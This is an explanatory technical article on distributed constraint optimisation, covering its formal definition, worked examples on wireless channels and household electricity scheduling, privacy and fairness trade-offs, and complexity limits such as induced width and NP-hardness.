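# Distributed constraint optimisation for coordinating many self-interested agents, and the limits on its scale

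## What a distributed constraint optimisation problem is

A distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP) is a mathematical model of a group of agents who each control one part of a joint decision and exchange messages to try to minimise its total cost. An agent is usually a computer program, which may act for a person, a household, a robot or a satellite. The model comes from the study of multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence. Researchers have applied it to meeting schedules, sensor networks, power distribution and, more recently, fleets of Earth-observing satellites. In all of these, an agent's best choice depends on what some of the others choose, and no agent has a description of the whole problem.

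### The definition

Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, a survey of the field, define a DCOP as a tuple $\langle A, X, D, F, \alpha \rangle$ with five parts:

- $A$ is a finite set of agents.
- $X$ is a finite set of variables. A variable is one thing that somebody has to decide, such as the channel a radio transmitter will use.
- $D$ holds a domain for each variable, which is the finite list of values the variable can take.
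- $F$ is a set of cost functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Each covers some of the variables (its scope) and gives a cost for every combination of their values. Much of the literature uses the word "constraint" for the same thing.
- $\alpha$ is a mapping that assigns each variable to the one agent that controls it.

An agent may control several variables. Most papers on algorithms give each agent exactly one, and then use "agent" and "variable" interchangeably.

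A complete assignment $\sigma$ gives every variable a value. Its global cost is the sum of all the cost functions, and the agents want the assignment with the smallest sum:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(\sigma_{S_i})$$

Here $S_i$ is the scope of $f_i$, and $\sigma_{S_i}$ denotes the values that $\sigma$ gives to the variables in that scope. Some papers maximise utilities instead of minimising costs, which changes only the signs.

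Adding up the costs is a choice about what counts as a good outcome. *ADOPT-ing*, a paper on DCOP algorithms, contrasts summing costs with models in which agents try to help whichever of them is worst off. When costs are summed, an outcome that costs three agents 0, 0 and 9 is better than one that costs them 4 each.

A cost is either a non-negative number or a special value, often written as infinity, that marks a combination as forbidden. An assignment that contains a forbidden combination is itself forbidden, however low its other costs are. A cost function is hard if its only values are zero and "forbidden". All other cost functions are soft. A soft function can still forbid some combinations, as two of the three in the next example do.

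### An example with three agents

Yeoh and Yokoo (2012), in *Distributed Problem Solving*, describe three wireless access points whose broadcast regions overlap. Each has to pick a channel. Two access points on the same channel would interfere, so the cost tables forbid that, and the remaining pairs of channels carry different costs because some channels suffer more interference from outside. Access point 1 can use channel a, b or c, access point 2 can use a or b, and access point 3 can use b or c. Each pair of access points shares one cost table:

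| Points 1 and 2 | Cost | Points 1 and 3 | Cost | Points 2 and 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | ∞ | a, b | 0 | a, b | 0 |
| a, b | 0 | a, c | 0 | a, c | 0 |
| b, a | 5 | b, b | ∞ | b, b | ∞ |
| b, b | ∞ | b, c | 5 | b, c | 0 |
| c, a | 10 | c, b | 10 | | |
| c, b | 10 | c, c | ∞ | | |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 joint choices. Nine of them put two access points on the same channel. That leaves three, written in the order of the access points:

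- (a, b, c) costs 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.
- (b, a, c) costs 5 + 5 + 0 = 10.
- (c, a, b) costs 10 + 10 + 0 = 20.

So the optimum is (a, b, c). But suppose the access points start at (b, a, c). Access point 1 can't move to a or c, because access points 2 and 3 are there, and neither of them can move to b, because access point 1 is there. No access point can lower the cost alone, although 1 and 2 could bring it to zero by swapping. The same is true of (c, a, b), which has a cost of 20: no access point can improve on it alone.

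The constraint graph shows which agents affect each other. It has one node per variable and an edge between any two variables that share a cost function. Agents whose variables share a cost function are neighbours. The three access points form a triangle, so each is a neighbour of the other two. In a larger problem, most pairs of agents may not be neighbours. Fioretto and colleagues give an example with four variables, where one cost function covers variables 1, 2 and 3 and another covers 2 and 4. Variables 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, while variable 4 is connected only to variable 2, so its agent has a single neighbour. How interconnected the graph is, usually measured by its induced width, has a large effect on how hard it is to find an exact solution.

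An edge in this graph is a logical relation and need not correspond to a cable or radio link. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1998) stress this distinction in *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* and assume that a reliable network carries the messages.

Twelve joint choices are easy to list, but the random test problems in *Socially Motivated Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* (Ze'evi, Zivan and Lev) have 100 agents with ten values each, which makes $10^{100}$ joint choices. Finding the optimum of a DCOP is NP-hard. A method that did it in polynomial time for every DCOP would also give polynomial-time methods for a huge family of other problems, and nobody has found one. Researchers work on two kinds of algorithm. A complete algorithm guarantees an optimal answer if it runs to the end, while an incomplete algorithm gives up that guarantee to save time, memory or messages.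 Letting each access point switch channel whenever the switch lowers the cost is an incomplete method, and if it started from (b, a, c), no access point would switch. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since Adopt, the algorithm presented in *ADOPT* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2005), is complete but can also stop early with a proven limit on its error. *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing* (Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical systems often rely on incomplete methods because complete ones typically need exponential time or communication.

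### What the standard model takes for granted

The definition does not specify what each agent knows. By the convention that Fioretto and colleagues set out, an agent knows a cost function only if it involves one of the agent's own variables. For example, access point 3 does not know the table that access points 1 and 2 share. An agent also knows its neighbours, their variables and their domains, and it can send messages only to those neighbours. Yeoh and Yokoo add that messages may arrive late but do arrive. Some complete algorithms break the convention by letting agents that are not neighbours exchange messages.

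The variables, domains and costs also stay fixed while the agents work on the problem, and the tables give the exact cost of every joint choice. Yeoh, in *Towards Improving the Expressivity and Scalability of Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, points to two further assumptions, that every cost has been specified in advance and that each variable has already been assigned to an agent. The first is often false where people are involved. In a home-automation problem, for example, the costs are the residents' preferences, and someone has to ask the residents about these before they can be put in a table.

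Researchers have built extensions that relax each of these assumptions, usually with a drawback. A dynamic DCOP, for instance, lets the problem change over time. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) covers a case where new conditions keep arriving unpredictably. Solving each snapshot of the problem optimally does not necessarily give the best performance over the whole run, and computing that best performance requires knowing the future.

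Finally, the agents cooperate. They run the algorithm as designed, report their costs truthfully, and accept the result. Yeoh and Yokoo suggest this might be reasonable if the agents belong to one team, or if somebody has arranged incentives so that what is good for each agent is good for the group. The model itself doesn't include such incentives and assumes they already work.

### Where the model came from

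The DCOP grew out of a simpler model in which constraints are either satisfied or broken. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, in *Distributed Constraint Satisfaction for Formalizing Distributed Problem Solving* (1992), proposed distributed constraint satisfaction as a common language for cooperative problem solving, and they formalised it more fully in a 1998 paper. In this model, the agents look for any assignment of values that breaks no constraint. They work at the same time, without a central controller, and tell each other when a combination of values has led to a dead end.

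If constraints can only be satisfied or broken, the model gives no answer when no assignment satisfies them all, and no way to choose when many do. Replacing "satisfied or broken" with a number solves both problems. A distributed branch-and-bound method for problems with costs existed by 1997, according to Fioretto and colleagues' survey. Petcu and Faltings, in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, credit Modi, Shen and colleagues with extending asynchronous search to optimisation in *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2003). That paper introduced Adopt, and a journal version followed in 2005. Adopt guarantees the quality of the overall answer while letting agents run asynchronously, which earlier methods could not do. This is possible because its agents act on cautious estimates of cost instead of waiting until they are certain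 about everyone else. Petcu and Faltings published another complete method, DPOP, in 2005. It adapts dynamic programming and sends far fewer messages, though some can be enormous.

### Why distribute the problem at all

If one agent could collect every variable and cost function, it could solve the problem alone with ordinary methods, as Yokoo and colleagues concede in their 1998 paper. Anyone who distributes the problem therefore needs a reason to do so.

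One reason not to solve the problem centrally is communication. In the wireless example, an access point may be many network hops from a central server but only one hop from its neighbours. Yokoo and colleagues add that agents would have to translate their constraints. An agent may hold its constraint as complicated internal code, which it has to turn into something like a table of all the combinations before anyone else can use it. Zilberstein and colleagues note that a ground controller who sends satellites their commands well in advance will struggle to respond to a disaster. A central server is also a single point of failure.

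When agents act for individuals, the reason people most readily give for distributing the problem is privacy. Someone whose software books their meetings may not want a stranger's server to hold their whole calendar. But distribution doesn't make the calendar secret. Ze'evi and colleagues point out that an agent reveals something about its preferences even by changing its value. Researchers now measure how much private information an algorithm leaks as well as how good its answers are.

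There may also be no central decision-maker that everyone accepts. Companies that share a network, or households that share a power line, might be willing to negotiate with each other but not to let any one of them decide. A distributed algorithm removes the need to appoint a decision-maker, although the participants still have to agree on the algorithm.

The distributed problem is as hard as the central one, and each agent has less information than a central solver would. If communication is easy, the data are not sensitive and everybody trusts the same operator, a central solver is probably better.

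### Three meanings of "self-interested"

An agent with interests of its own could be any of three different things, which a small example helps to distinguish. Five households each have to run a heavy electrical load in one of two hours. The loads are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 units, and the grid works best with 6 units in each hour, so the grid cost is the squared deviation from 6, summed over the two hours. This cost is zero when the two loads of 3 run in one hour and the three loads of 2 run in the other, whichever hour comes first. Now suppose that household A, which has a load of 3, and two of the households with a load of 2 dislike the later hour, which adds a cost of 1 for each of them that uses it. The lowest total cost is then 1, reached by putting both loads of 3 in the later hour, and household A bears all of it.

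Household A may have a private preference that counts in the shared total. It states the preference truthfully and accepts the later hour if that gives the lowest total cost. A DCOP can express this by treating the household's discomfort as another cost function, over one variable. The classical model is still restrictive for people. In *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues (2014) observe that a classical cost function gives a single figure for all the agents it involves, and they extend the model so that each agent can have a different figure. Their agents remain cooperative and follow the procedure even when it leaves them worse off.

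If every agent counts the shared costs in full as its own, any move that lowers an agent's own cost lowers the global cost by the same amount. Game theorists call this a potential game. An agent that considers only its own cost makes the same one-step moves as an agent trying to lower the global cost, and both can get stuck at (b, a, c) in the wireless example. Zilberstein and colleagues use this link to borrow algorithms from game theory. The link does not show that a DCOP can handle selfish people, because household A may not count any of the grid cost as its own.

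Alternatively, household A may care more about its own cost than about the total. Ze'evi and colleagues study agents of this kind, whose behaviour they call partial cooperation. Each agent $i$ has a baseline cost $\mu_i$, which it expects if it acts selfishly, and a tolerance $\lambda_i$ for costs above that baseline. In the basic version of the model, a joint choice is feasible only if every agent's cost is at most $\mu_i + \lambda_i$. Their examples include a professor who agrees to teach one extra course for the good of the department but refuses a second. If household A has a baseline of 0 and a tolerance below 1, it openly refuses the later hour, and the best total left is 2.

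Household A may instead act strategically. Suppose it reports a cost of 4 for the later hour. Every joint choice that gives it that hour now appears to cost at least 4, while the best alternative costs 2, so an algorithm that works perfectly will give household A the earlier hour. Its true cost falls from 1 to 0, while the true total rises from 1 to 2. An open refusal would do the same damage, but here the other households cannot see it. *M-DPOP*, a paper that adapts Petcu and Faltings's method to strategic agents, treats existing DCOP algorithms as easy to manipulate in two ways, by misreporting private information and by departing from the algorithm. A procedure is faithful if no agent acting alone can gain by doing either, and achieving this usually requires payments that make honesty worthwhile.

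The classical model accounts for private preferences at most. It doesn't allow for agents that refuse to accept a loss for the group's benefit, or prevent agents from lying.

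## Writing a coordination problem in this form

To write a real problem as a DCOP, a modeller has to specify the agents, what each one decides, the values it can choose from, and the cost functions that link it to other agents. Most problems can be modelled in several ways, and the choice affects how hard the problem is to solve and how good the best available solution can be. Home electricity use is a useful example because researchers have modelled it at several levels of detail.

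### Agents, variables and values

An agent could be a single appliance, a household or a district. In *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimisation*, Fanitabasi and Pournaras (2019) built a phone app in which people entered when they wanted to run each appliance and how far they would shift that time. Their method could work at any of these levels. Making the household the agent lets the details of who showers when stay inside the home.

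When a household has to make decisions about several appliances, the modeller can give each appliance its own variable, and then needs cost functions that rule out combinations the household can't carry out. *A Realistic Dataset for the Smart Home Device Scheduling Problem for DCOPs* (2017) models homes in this detail, with physical models of how devices affect things such as temperature and cleanliness, and provides 2,351 test problems.

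The alternative is to give each household one variable, whose values are plans for the whole day. This suits existing algorithms, since papers such as *GDBA Revisited* (2025) still assume one variable per agent. It also removes some constraints. If nobody may shower while the oven is on, the household's software deletes every plan in which the two overlap and doesn't need to share the rule with other agents.

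The drawback is that the list of plans grows quickly. If a resident accepts a start time up to $f$ minutes earlier or later than preferred, and the plans use time steps of $g$ minutes, Fanitabasi and Pournaras generate $2f/g + 1$ plans. A kettle booked for 18:00 with two minutes of flexibility has five plans at one-minute steps. An appliance that can move by up to an hour either way has 121, and two such appliances have 121 × 121 = 14,641 combined plans. With 15-minute steps there are only 81 combinations, but the model no longer shows whether two short loads in the same quarter of an hour overlap.

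### The plan-selection form

In the plan-selection form, each agent selects exactly one plan from a short list. Every plan is a vector, or list of numbers, of the same length. A household's vector might hold its electricity use in each hour. Entries can also represent places, as in the bike-sharing problem in *Structural Self-adaptation for Decentralized Pervasive Intelligence* (Nikolić and Pournaras, 2019), where each station has one entry, with −1 where a cyclist takes a bike and +1 where the cyclist returns it. The agents in *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning* (2020) are self-driving cars.

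Adding up the selected plans entry by entry gives the total, such as the whole neighbourhood's electricity use in each hour. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, define three costs. With $N$ agents, where agent $a$ selects plan $p_a$ and this plan causes it discomfort $l(p_a)$, they are:

$$G = f\Big(\sum_a p_a\Big), \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a l(p_a), \qquad U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_a \big(l(p_a) - L\big)^2}$$

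$G$ is the inefficiency, which depends only on the total. The function $f$ is often the variance of the total's entries, which is small when the load is spread evenly. $L$ is the mean discomfort. $U$ is the unfairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort across agents. The agents try to minimise a weighted combination:

$$\gamma G + \beta L + \alpha U, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

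where each weight is between 0 and 1. In DCOP terms, an agent's variable is its choice of plan and its domain is its list of plans. Each agent's discomfort is a cost function over one variable, while the inefficiency and the unfairness depend on everyone's.

Unfairness is zero whenever all agents are equally badly off, so it makes little sense to minimise it without also putting some weight on discomfort. The agents can compute unfairness from the sum of their discomforts and the sum of the squares, so they don't need a list of each agent's discomfort.

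How to measure discomfort is another modelling choice. *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (Khalid and Pournaras, 2025) uses the root-mean-square difference between the selected plan and the preferred one. By this measure, if nothing else is running, moving a one-hour wash by one hour causes as much discomfort as moving it by six, because the two plans' vectors differ by the same amounts. Fanitabasi and Pournaras instead use the distance from the preferred start time, scaled so that the largest shift a person allowed counts as 1. Somebody who allowed a five-minute shift and somebody who allowed a two-hour shift can then have the same discomfort, which affects what "unfairness" means.

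### Five households and two hours

The five households from the previous section fit this form, with the squared deviation from 6 units as the inefficiency. A and B have the loads of 3, and A, C and D are the ones who dislike the later hour. Each household has two plans: A's are (3, 0) and (0, 3), for the earlier and the later hour. Three of the 32 joint choices show how the costs pull against each other:

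| Households in the later hour | Loads | Inefficiency | Mean discomfort | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6, 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| C, D, E | 6, 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| B, E | 7, 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Sending B and E to the later hour causes no discomfort but leaves the load slightly uneven. With equal weights of one third, sending A and B is still the better choice. If $\alpha$ is zero, sending B and E is better only when $\gamma$ is below 1/11, because an inefficiency of 2 is much larger than a mean discomfort of 0.2. The weights reflect the relative importance of the three goals only if the costs have similar scales.

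Nikolić and colleagues ran into this problem on a much larger scale when they tried 5,151 combinations of weights on artificial, household energy and bike-sharing data. Inefficiency dominated the result in all three datasets, and the other two costs dominated only as $\gamma$ approached zero. Dividing each cost by its typical range before weighting it would make the weights easier to interpret.

### Why a shared total links everyone

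The inefficiency looks like a single cost function over all five households, but it can be split into pairs. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if household $i$ uses the earlier hour and $-1$ if it uses the later one, and let $w_i$ be its load. The loads add up to 12, so the earlier hour carries $6 + S/2$ and the later hour $6 - S/2$, where $S = \sum_i s_i w_i$. Both hours are $S/2$ away from 6. The cost is therefore

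$$2\left(\frac{S}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{S^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j w_i w_j = 15 + \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j w_i w_j$$

because $s_i^2$ is always 1 and the squared loads add up to 9 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 30. Each pair of households adds the product of their loads if they use the same hour and subtracts it if they don't. When A and B share one hour and C, D and E share the other, A and B contribute 9, the three pairs among C, D and E contribute 4 each, and the six mixed pairs contribute −6 each. The total is 15 + 9 + 12 − 36 = 0.

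The standard definition of a DCOP doesn't allow negative costs, but adding $w_i w_j$ to both outcomes for each pair removes them. The cost is then $2 w_i w_j$ when the pair share an hour and zero when they don't. This raises the cost of every joint choice by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is best.

There are ten pairs among five households, and every pair has a cost table. The constraint graph is complete: each household is a neighbour of all the others. The same thing happens with longer plans. If $t$ is the target for the total, then

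$$\Big\|\sum_a p_a - t\Big\|^2 = \|t\|^2 + \sum_a \big(\|p_a\|^2 - 2\,t \cdot p_a\big) + 2\sum_{a<b} p_a \cdot p_b$$

The terms in the middle each depend on one agent. The last sum has a term for every pair of agents, a product that is large when both use a lot of electricity at the same times. Two agents are neighbours unless this product is the same whichever plans they choose, for example because they never use electricity at the same time. A thousand households form 499,500 pairs, and if every pair are neighbours the graph is complete, which exact methods handle poorly.

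A complete graph also weakens the privacy that people expect from a distributed method. Household A knows the cost tables it shares with others, so it can work out their loads. If its table with C shows a cost of 12 for sharing an hour, A can divide 12 by twice its own load and learn that C's load is 2. In methods built for plan selection, such as I-EPOS, agents exchange sums of plans instead of pairwise tables.

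Unfairness also depends on every agent's choice. Majumdar, Qin and Pournaras (2023), in *Discrete-choice Multi-agent Optimization*, measure it by the variance of discomfort, which splits into terms for pairs of agents in the same way. The standard deviation generally can't be split like this because of the square root, so it has to stay a single function of all the agents' choices.

If the cost is linear, the agents don't need to coordinate. Nikolić and Pournaras give the example of minimising total power demand, which each agent does by choosing its own lowest-demand plan. Suppose electricity costs 1 per unit in the earlier hour and 2 in the later one. The five households minimise the total bill by all choosing the earlier hour, without exchanging messages. But the loads are then 12 and 0, which gives a squared-deviation cost of 72, the highest possible. Khalid and Pournaras warn that households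 in real grids can create a new peak in this way when they independently move their use to off-peak hours.

### When two agents pay different costs

Nikolić and colleagues also let each agent have its own weights, so the agents no longer minimise the same function and the problem isn't strictly a DCOP. There is a related difficulty when one joint choice costs two agents different amounts. For example, if heavy demand raises the price of electricity, the users who consume the most pay most of the increase.

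The asymmetric DCOPs of Grinshpoun and colleagues can represent such cases. In their example, agent 1 chooses a or b and agent 2 chooses x or y. Each cell gives agent 1's cost, then agent 2's:

| | Agent 2 chooses x | Agent 2 chooses y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 3, 4 (total 7) | 6, 1 (total 7) |
| Agent 1 chooses b | 7, 2 (total 9) | 5, 8 (total 13) |

Suppose the agents are at (a, y). Agent 1 can cut its own cost from 6 to 5 by switching to b, but this raises agent 2's cost from 1 to 8 and the total from 7 to 13. If each agent considers only its own cost, agent 2 then switches to x, agent 1 switches back to a, agent 2 switches back to y, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

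Adding a private discomfort cost for each agent does not repair the standard model here, because no combination of a shared cost and a private cost for each value can reproduce all eight numbers. Agent 1's costs imply that, from x to y, the shared cost rises by 3 if agent 1 plays a and falls by 2 if agent 1 plays b. To match agent 2's costs, agent 2's private cost would then have to be 6 lower for y than for x in the top row and 8 higher in the bottom row, but a private cost cannot depend on the other agent's choice.

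If only the total matters, the agents could add their two tables and solve an ordinary DCOP with entries 7, 7, 9 and 13. This would give the correct optimum, but agent 1 could subtract its own costs from the combined table and recover everything agent 2 wanted to keep private, including the costs of joint choices the agents were never going to make.

An older workaround gives each agent its own copy of every neighbour's variable, with hard constraints that force the copies to match the originals. This keeps the tables separate but makes the problem much bigger. The two-by-two example grows from 4 combinations to 16, and a typical problem grows from 10 variables to 46. Simple local search also fails, because once all the copies match, changing any one value breaks a hard constraint, so every consistent assignment looks like a local optimum.

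Grinshpoun and colleagues tested algorithms that work directly on the asymmetric model. On random problems with 6 agents, their complete algorithms needed several orders of magnitude less computation than three of the four existing algorithms needed on the version with copies. The fourth, BnB-ADOPT, took about as long but sent many more messages. None of the four finished the problems with 10 agents. On these larger problems, the best new algorithm did about 30–40% more computation than adding the tables required and sent almost ten times as many messages. This extra work seems reasonable for the sake of privacy, except on the harder problems, where the search revealed much of the private information anyway.

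Their results for incomplete algorithms are more encouraging. The most successful one, MCS-MGM, lets an agent transfer a cost to the neighbour that caused it. When agent 1 switches from a to b in the example, it gains only 1 while agent 2 loses 7. Agent 2 therefore tells agent 1 about its cost of 8, and agent 1 counts that cost as its own from then on. This raises agent 1's cost for the joint choice (b, y) from 5 to 13, so it returns to a and stays there. Across three families of problems with 200 agents each, MCS-MGM found the lowest-cost solutions and revealed only a little private information, nearly all of it in the first few rounds. The method depends on agents reporting their costs honestly, since an agent that exaggerates could steer its neighbours.

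### Common modelling mistakes

An algorithm can only choose among the plans it receives. If households A, C and D each listed only the earlier hour, that hour would carry at least 7 units, and no algorithm could bring the inefficiency below 2. Khalid and Pournaras found the same kind of limit with ten plans per household. Some households remained less comfortable than they needed to be even after the algorithm had converged. They remedy this by letting households swap individual time slots afterwards, provided one household gains and the other doesn't lose.

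Adding plans takes more computation, and the number of plans isn't the only thing that affects the results. Majumdar and colleagues gave 1,000 agents limits on their combined choices. Drones, with 64 plans each, met the limits in 61% of trials, and households, with 10 each, met them in 54%. The researchers attribute this difference to the drones' greater flexibility. But cyclists, with between 1 and 24 plans each, met the limits in only 19% of trials. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having more plans.

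A long list can also contain almost no variety. Fanitabasi and Pournaras simulated households using appliance schedules from 51 people. When each household submitted the ten plans with the lowest discomfort, the algorithm had little variety to choose from, because at one-minute steps the ten best plans for a single appliance all start within five minutes of the preferred time. A more varied sample, still weighted towards comfortable plans, cut the variance of total demand by about 54%, but average discomfort rose almost sixfold and average unfairness rose from 0.175 to 0.304.

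Plans may also differ greatly yet have nearly the same discomfort. A widely used energy dataset gives each of 5,600 users one real load profile and nine altered copies, made by swapping 15 or 30 random pairs of values or by shuffling all of them. On the scale that Nikolić and colleagues use, the original has a discomfort of 0 and the three kinds of copy have discomforts of about 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99, so an agent can hardly tell a mild change from a complete reshuffle. Households also couldn't realistically follow the copies, since nobody rearranges their electricity use at random in five-minute blocks. Results on this data are therefore better evidence of how well an algorithm balances vectors than of how comfortable people would be.

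Finally, a modeller may express a hard limit as a soft cost. Suppose a cable feeding the five households fails above 6.5 units. Loads of 7 and 5 have an inefficiency of only 2, and if the weight on inefficiency is low enough, the algorithm will choose them to reduce household A's discomfort, even though the load of 7 would make the cable fail. In all three of Majumdar and colleagues' applications, minimising soft costs alone produced totals that broke the limits.

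The solution is to forbid such choices, but a limit on a total can be awkward to write down. If the cable can carry 7 units, 18 of the 32 joint choices overload it. Yet for any two households, each combination of their hours appears in at least one safe joint choice, so a table for that pair cannot forbid a combination without also ruling out a safe choice. The limit needs a single cost function over all five households.

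Enforcing a limit can also make the result less efficient than it has to be. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate their method with three agents who have two plans each:

| Agent | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 5) | (2, 7) |
| B | (1, 3) | (5, 2) |
| C | (6, 2) | (3, 5) |

The most balanced total is (10, 10), but it is ruled out if the first entry may not exceed 9. In the first round the agents don't know what the others will choose, so each picks the plan that leaves the most room under the limit. The resulting total is (6, 15), although (9, 12) also respects the limit and is much better balanced. Later rounds can improve on this start. If both entries are limited to 9, no joint choice is feasible, because every one uses at least 20 units and the limits allow only 18. The modeller can check this by addition before running anything.

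## Estimating whether an exact optimum is within reach

Before choosing an algorithm, a modeller needs a rough idea of how much work an exact answer would take. The simplest estimate is the number of joint choices, which is $k^n$ for $n$ agents with $k$ plans each. The five households have $2^5 = 32$ joint choices, while 100 agents with 10 plans each have $10^{100}$. Every extra agent multiplies the count by $k$, so faster hardware helps very little. With 10 plans per agent, a computer ten times as fast can handle only one more agent in the same time.

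Nikolić and Pournaras give $k^N$ as the complexity of plan selection with a quadratic cost. This is an upper bound, since checking every combination always works, and some problems need far fewer checks. Suppose 1,000 agents with 10 plans each form a chain, in which each agent shares a cost table only with the agents before and after it. There are $10^{1000}$ joint choices, but a laptop can find the best one almost instantly because each agent directly affects only its neighbours. Agent 1 checks 100 combinations to find its best reply to each of agent 2's ten plans, then sends agent 2 the ten resulting costs. Agent 2 adds these to its own costs and does the same for agent 3. After 999 such steps and 99,900 combinations, agent 1,000 picks the plan with the lowest total, and the matching replies pass back down the chain.

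Now suppose 30 agents are all neighbours of each other. They have only $10^{30}$ joint choices, but agent 1's best reply depends on the plans of 29 others, so its table would need $10^{29}$ entries. Trying all the joint choices at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. Some dense problems have costs that allow a shortcut, but you can't tell which ones from the count alone.

### Induced width

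Induced width measures how large these tables become. To compute it, we choose an order for the variables and remove them from the constraint graph one at a time. At each removal, we count the variable's remaining neighbours, then add edges to connect all of those neighbours to each other. The largest count is the induced width under that order. The extra edges are necessary because removing a variable leaves a table covering all its remaining neighbours, which acts as a new cost function between them.

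Take the four-variable graph from the first section, in which variables 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and variable 4 is connected only to variable 2. Two orders give different results:

| Step | Order 4, 1, 2, 3 | Order 2, 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First removal | 4 has one neighbour (2) | 2 has three neighbours (1, 3, 4); add edges 1–4 and 3–4 |
| Second removal | 1 has two neighbours (2, 3) | 1 has two neighbours (3, 4) |
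| Third removal | 2 has one neighbour (3) | 3 has one neighbour (4) |
| Fourth removal | 3 has none | 4 has none |
| Induced width | 2 | 3 |

With ten values per variable, the largest table has 100 entries under the first order and 1,000 under the second. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest induced width that any order achieves. A chain has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. A 30 × 30 grid of agents has treewidth 30, although no agent has more than four neighbours, so an exact optimum can be out of reach even when the graph has few edges.

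A table over $w$ variables with 10 values each has $10^w$ entries. At 8 bytes per entry, and with a connection that carries 100 megabits per second, the sizes are:

| Induced width | Entries | Memory | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 kB | under a millisecond |
| 6 | 1 million | 8 MB | 0.6 seconds |
| 9 | 1 billion | 8 GB | 11 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 8 TB | 7 days |

Exact methods such as DPOP build tables of this kind, so they become impractical on ordinary devices at a width of around 9. The limit depends heavily on the number of values per variable. With two values, a width of 30 takes 8.6 GB. With 121 plans per household, as in the example of one appliance that can move by an hour either way, a width of 4 takes 1.7 GB and a width of 5 takes 207 GB.

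Sometimes the list of values is longer than it needs to be. For the centralised version of the problem, standard dynamic programming takes time proportional to $|D|^{tw}$ times a polynomial, where $|D|$ is the number of values and $tw$ is the treewidth. Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* that the base can be smaller than $|D|$ for some types of cost function. In the simplest case, two values play the same role in every shared cost and differ only in the agent's own cost. For example, a household may have two plans whose electricity use matches in every hour but which run the dishwasher and washing machine in opposite orders. The household can delete the less comfortable plan before anyone builds a table. This isn't safe if the agents also minimise unfairness, because each household's discomfort is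 then part of a shared cost.

### What a cost on the total does to the width

A squared cost on the total links every pair of households, because expanding the square gives a product term for each pair. The graph is therefore complete, so the first agent removed has $n - 1$ neighbours whatever the order, and the induced width is always $n - 1$. For the five households, this gives a table of $2^4 = 16$ entries. With ten plans per household and 8 bytes per entry, the table takes 8 GB for ten households and 8 TB for thirteen.

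Tables don't save work here. A program can check the $10^{10}$ joint choices of the ten households one at a time, keeping only the best so far, in a similar number of steps and with almost no memory. Writing the inefficiency as one cost function over all the households doesn't help either, because the constraint graph stays the same.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

A better algorithm might exploit something other than the graph, but only up to a limit. We can prove that this limit exists using just the five households.

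The proof uses a problem called Partition, which is known to be NP-complete. Given positive whole numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to $W$, Partition asks whether some of them add up to exactly $W/2$. To turn this into a DCOP, create one household for each number, with that number as its load and a choice of two hours. Give each pair of households its cost table from the previous section, with $2w_iw_j$ for sharing an hour and 0 otherwise. By the expansion there, the total cost is

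$$\sum_{\substack{i<j \\ \text{same hour}}} 2w_iw_j = \frac{S^2}{2} + \frac{W^2}{2} - \sum_i w_i^2$$

where $S$ is the difference between the loads in the two hours. Only $S$ depends on what the households choose. The cost therefore can't go below $W^2/2 - \sum_i w_i^2$, and it reaches this value exactly when $S = 0$, which means that the numbers can be split evenly.

For loads of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the bound is 72 − 30 = 42. Putting A and B in one hour and C, D and E in the other costs 18 for A and B and 8 for each of the three pairs among C, D and E. The total is 42, which meets the bound, so the answer to Partition is yes. For loads of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, the bound is 98 − 40 = 58. An even split would need 7 units in each hour, but no combination of these loads adds up to 7. The best split is 6 and 8, so $S = 2$ and the lowest cost is 60.

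Writing the tables takes little time, because there are $n(n-1)/2$ of them with four entries each. A single table over all the households would have $2^n$ entries, and writing it down would take too long for the proof to work. An algorithm that solved every DCOP in polynomial time would therefore solve Partition in polynomial time, and with it every other problem in NP. The proof uses only two plans per household, two hours and no discomfort, so simplifying a model to this case doesn't make the general problem easy.

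### When there are only a few time slots

Even so, this two-hour problem is usually easy in practice. The grid cost depends only on the load in the earlier hour, so a program can keep a list of the totals possible so far. The list starts with 0. Household A either adds its 3 units to the earlier hour or doesn't, which gives totals of 0 and 3. After B the list is 0, 3 and 6, and after C it is 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. After all five households there are 11 possible totals instead of 32 joint choices. If discomfort matters, the program also stores the lowest discomfort at which each total can be reached.

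For a thousand households with whole-number loads of at most 100 units, there are $2^{1000}$ joint choices and the constraint graph has width 999, but there are at most 100,001 possible totals. The program therefore needs about 200 million additions, which take around a second.

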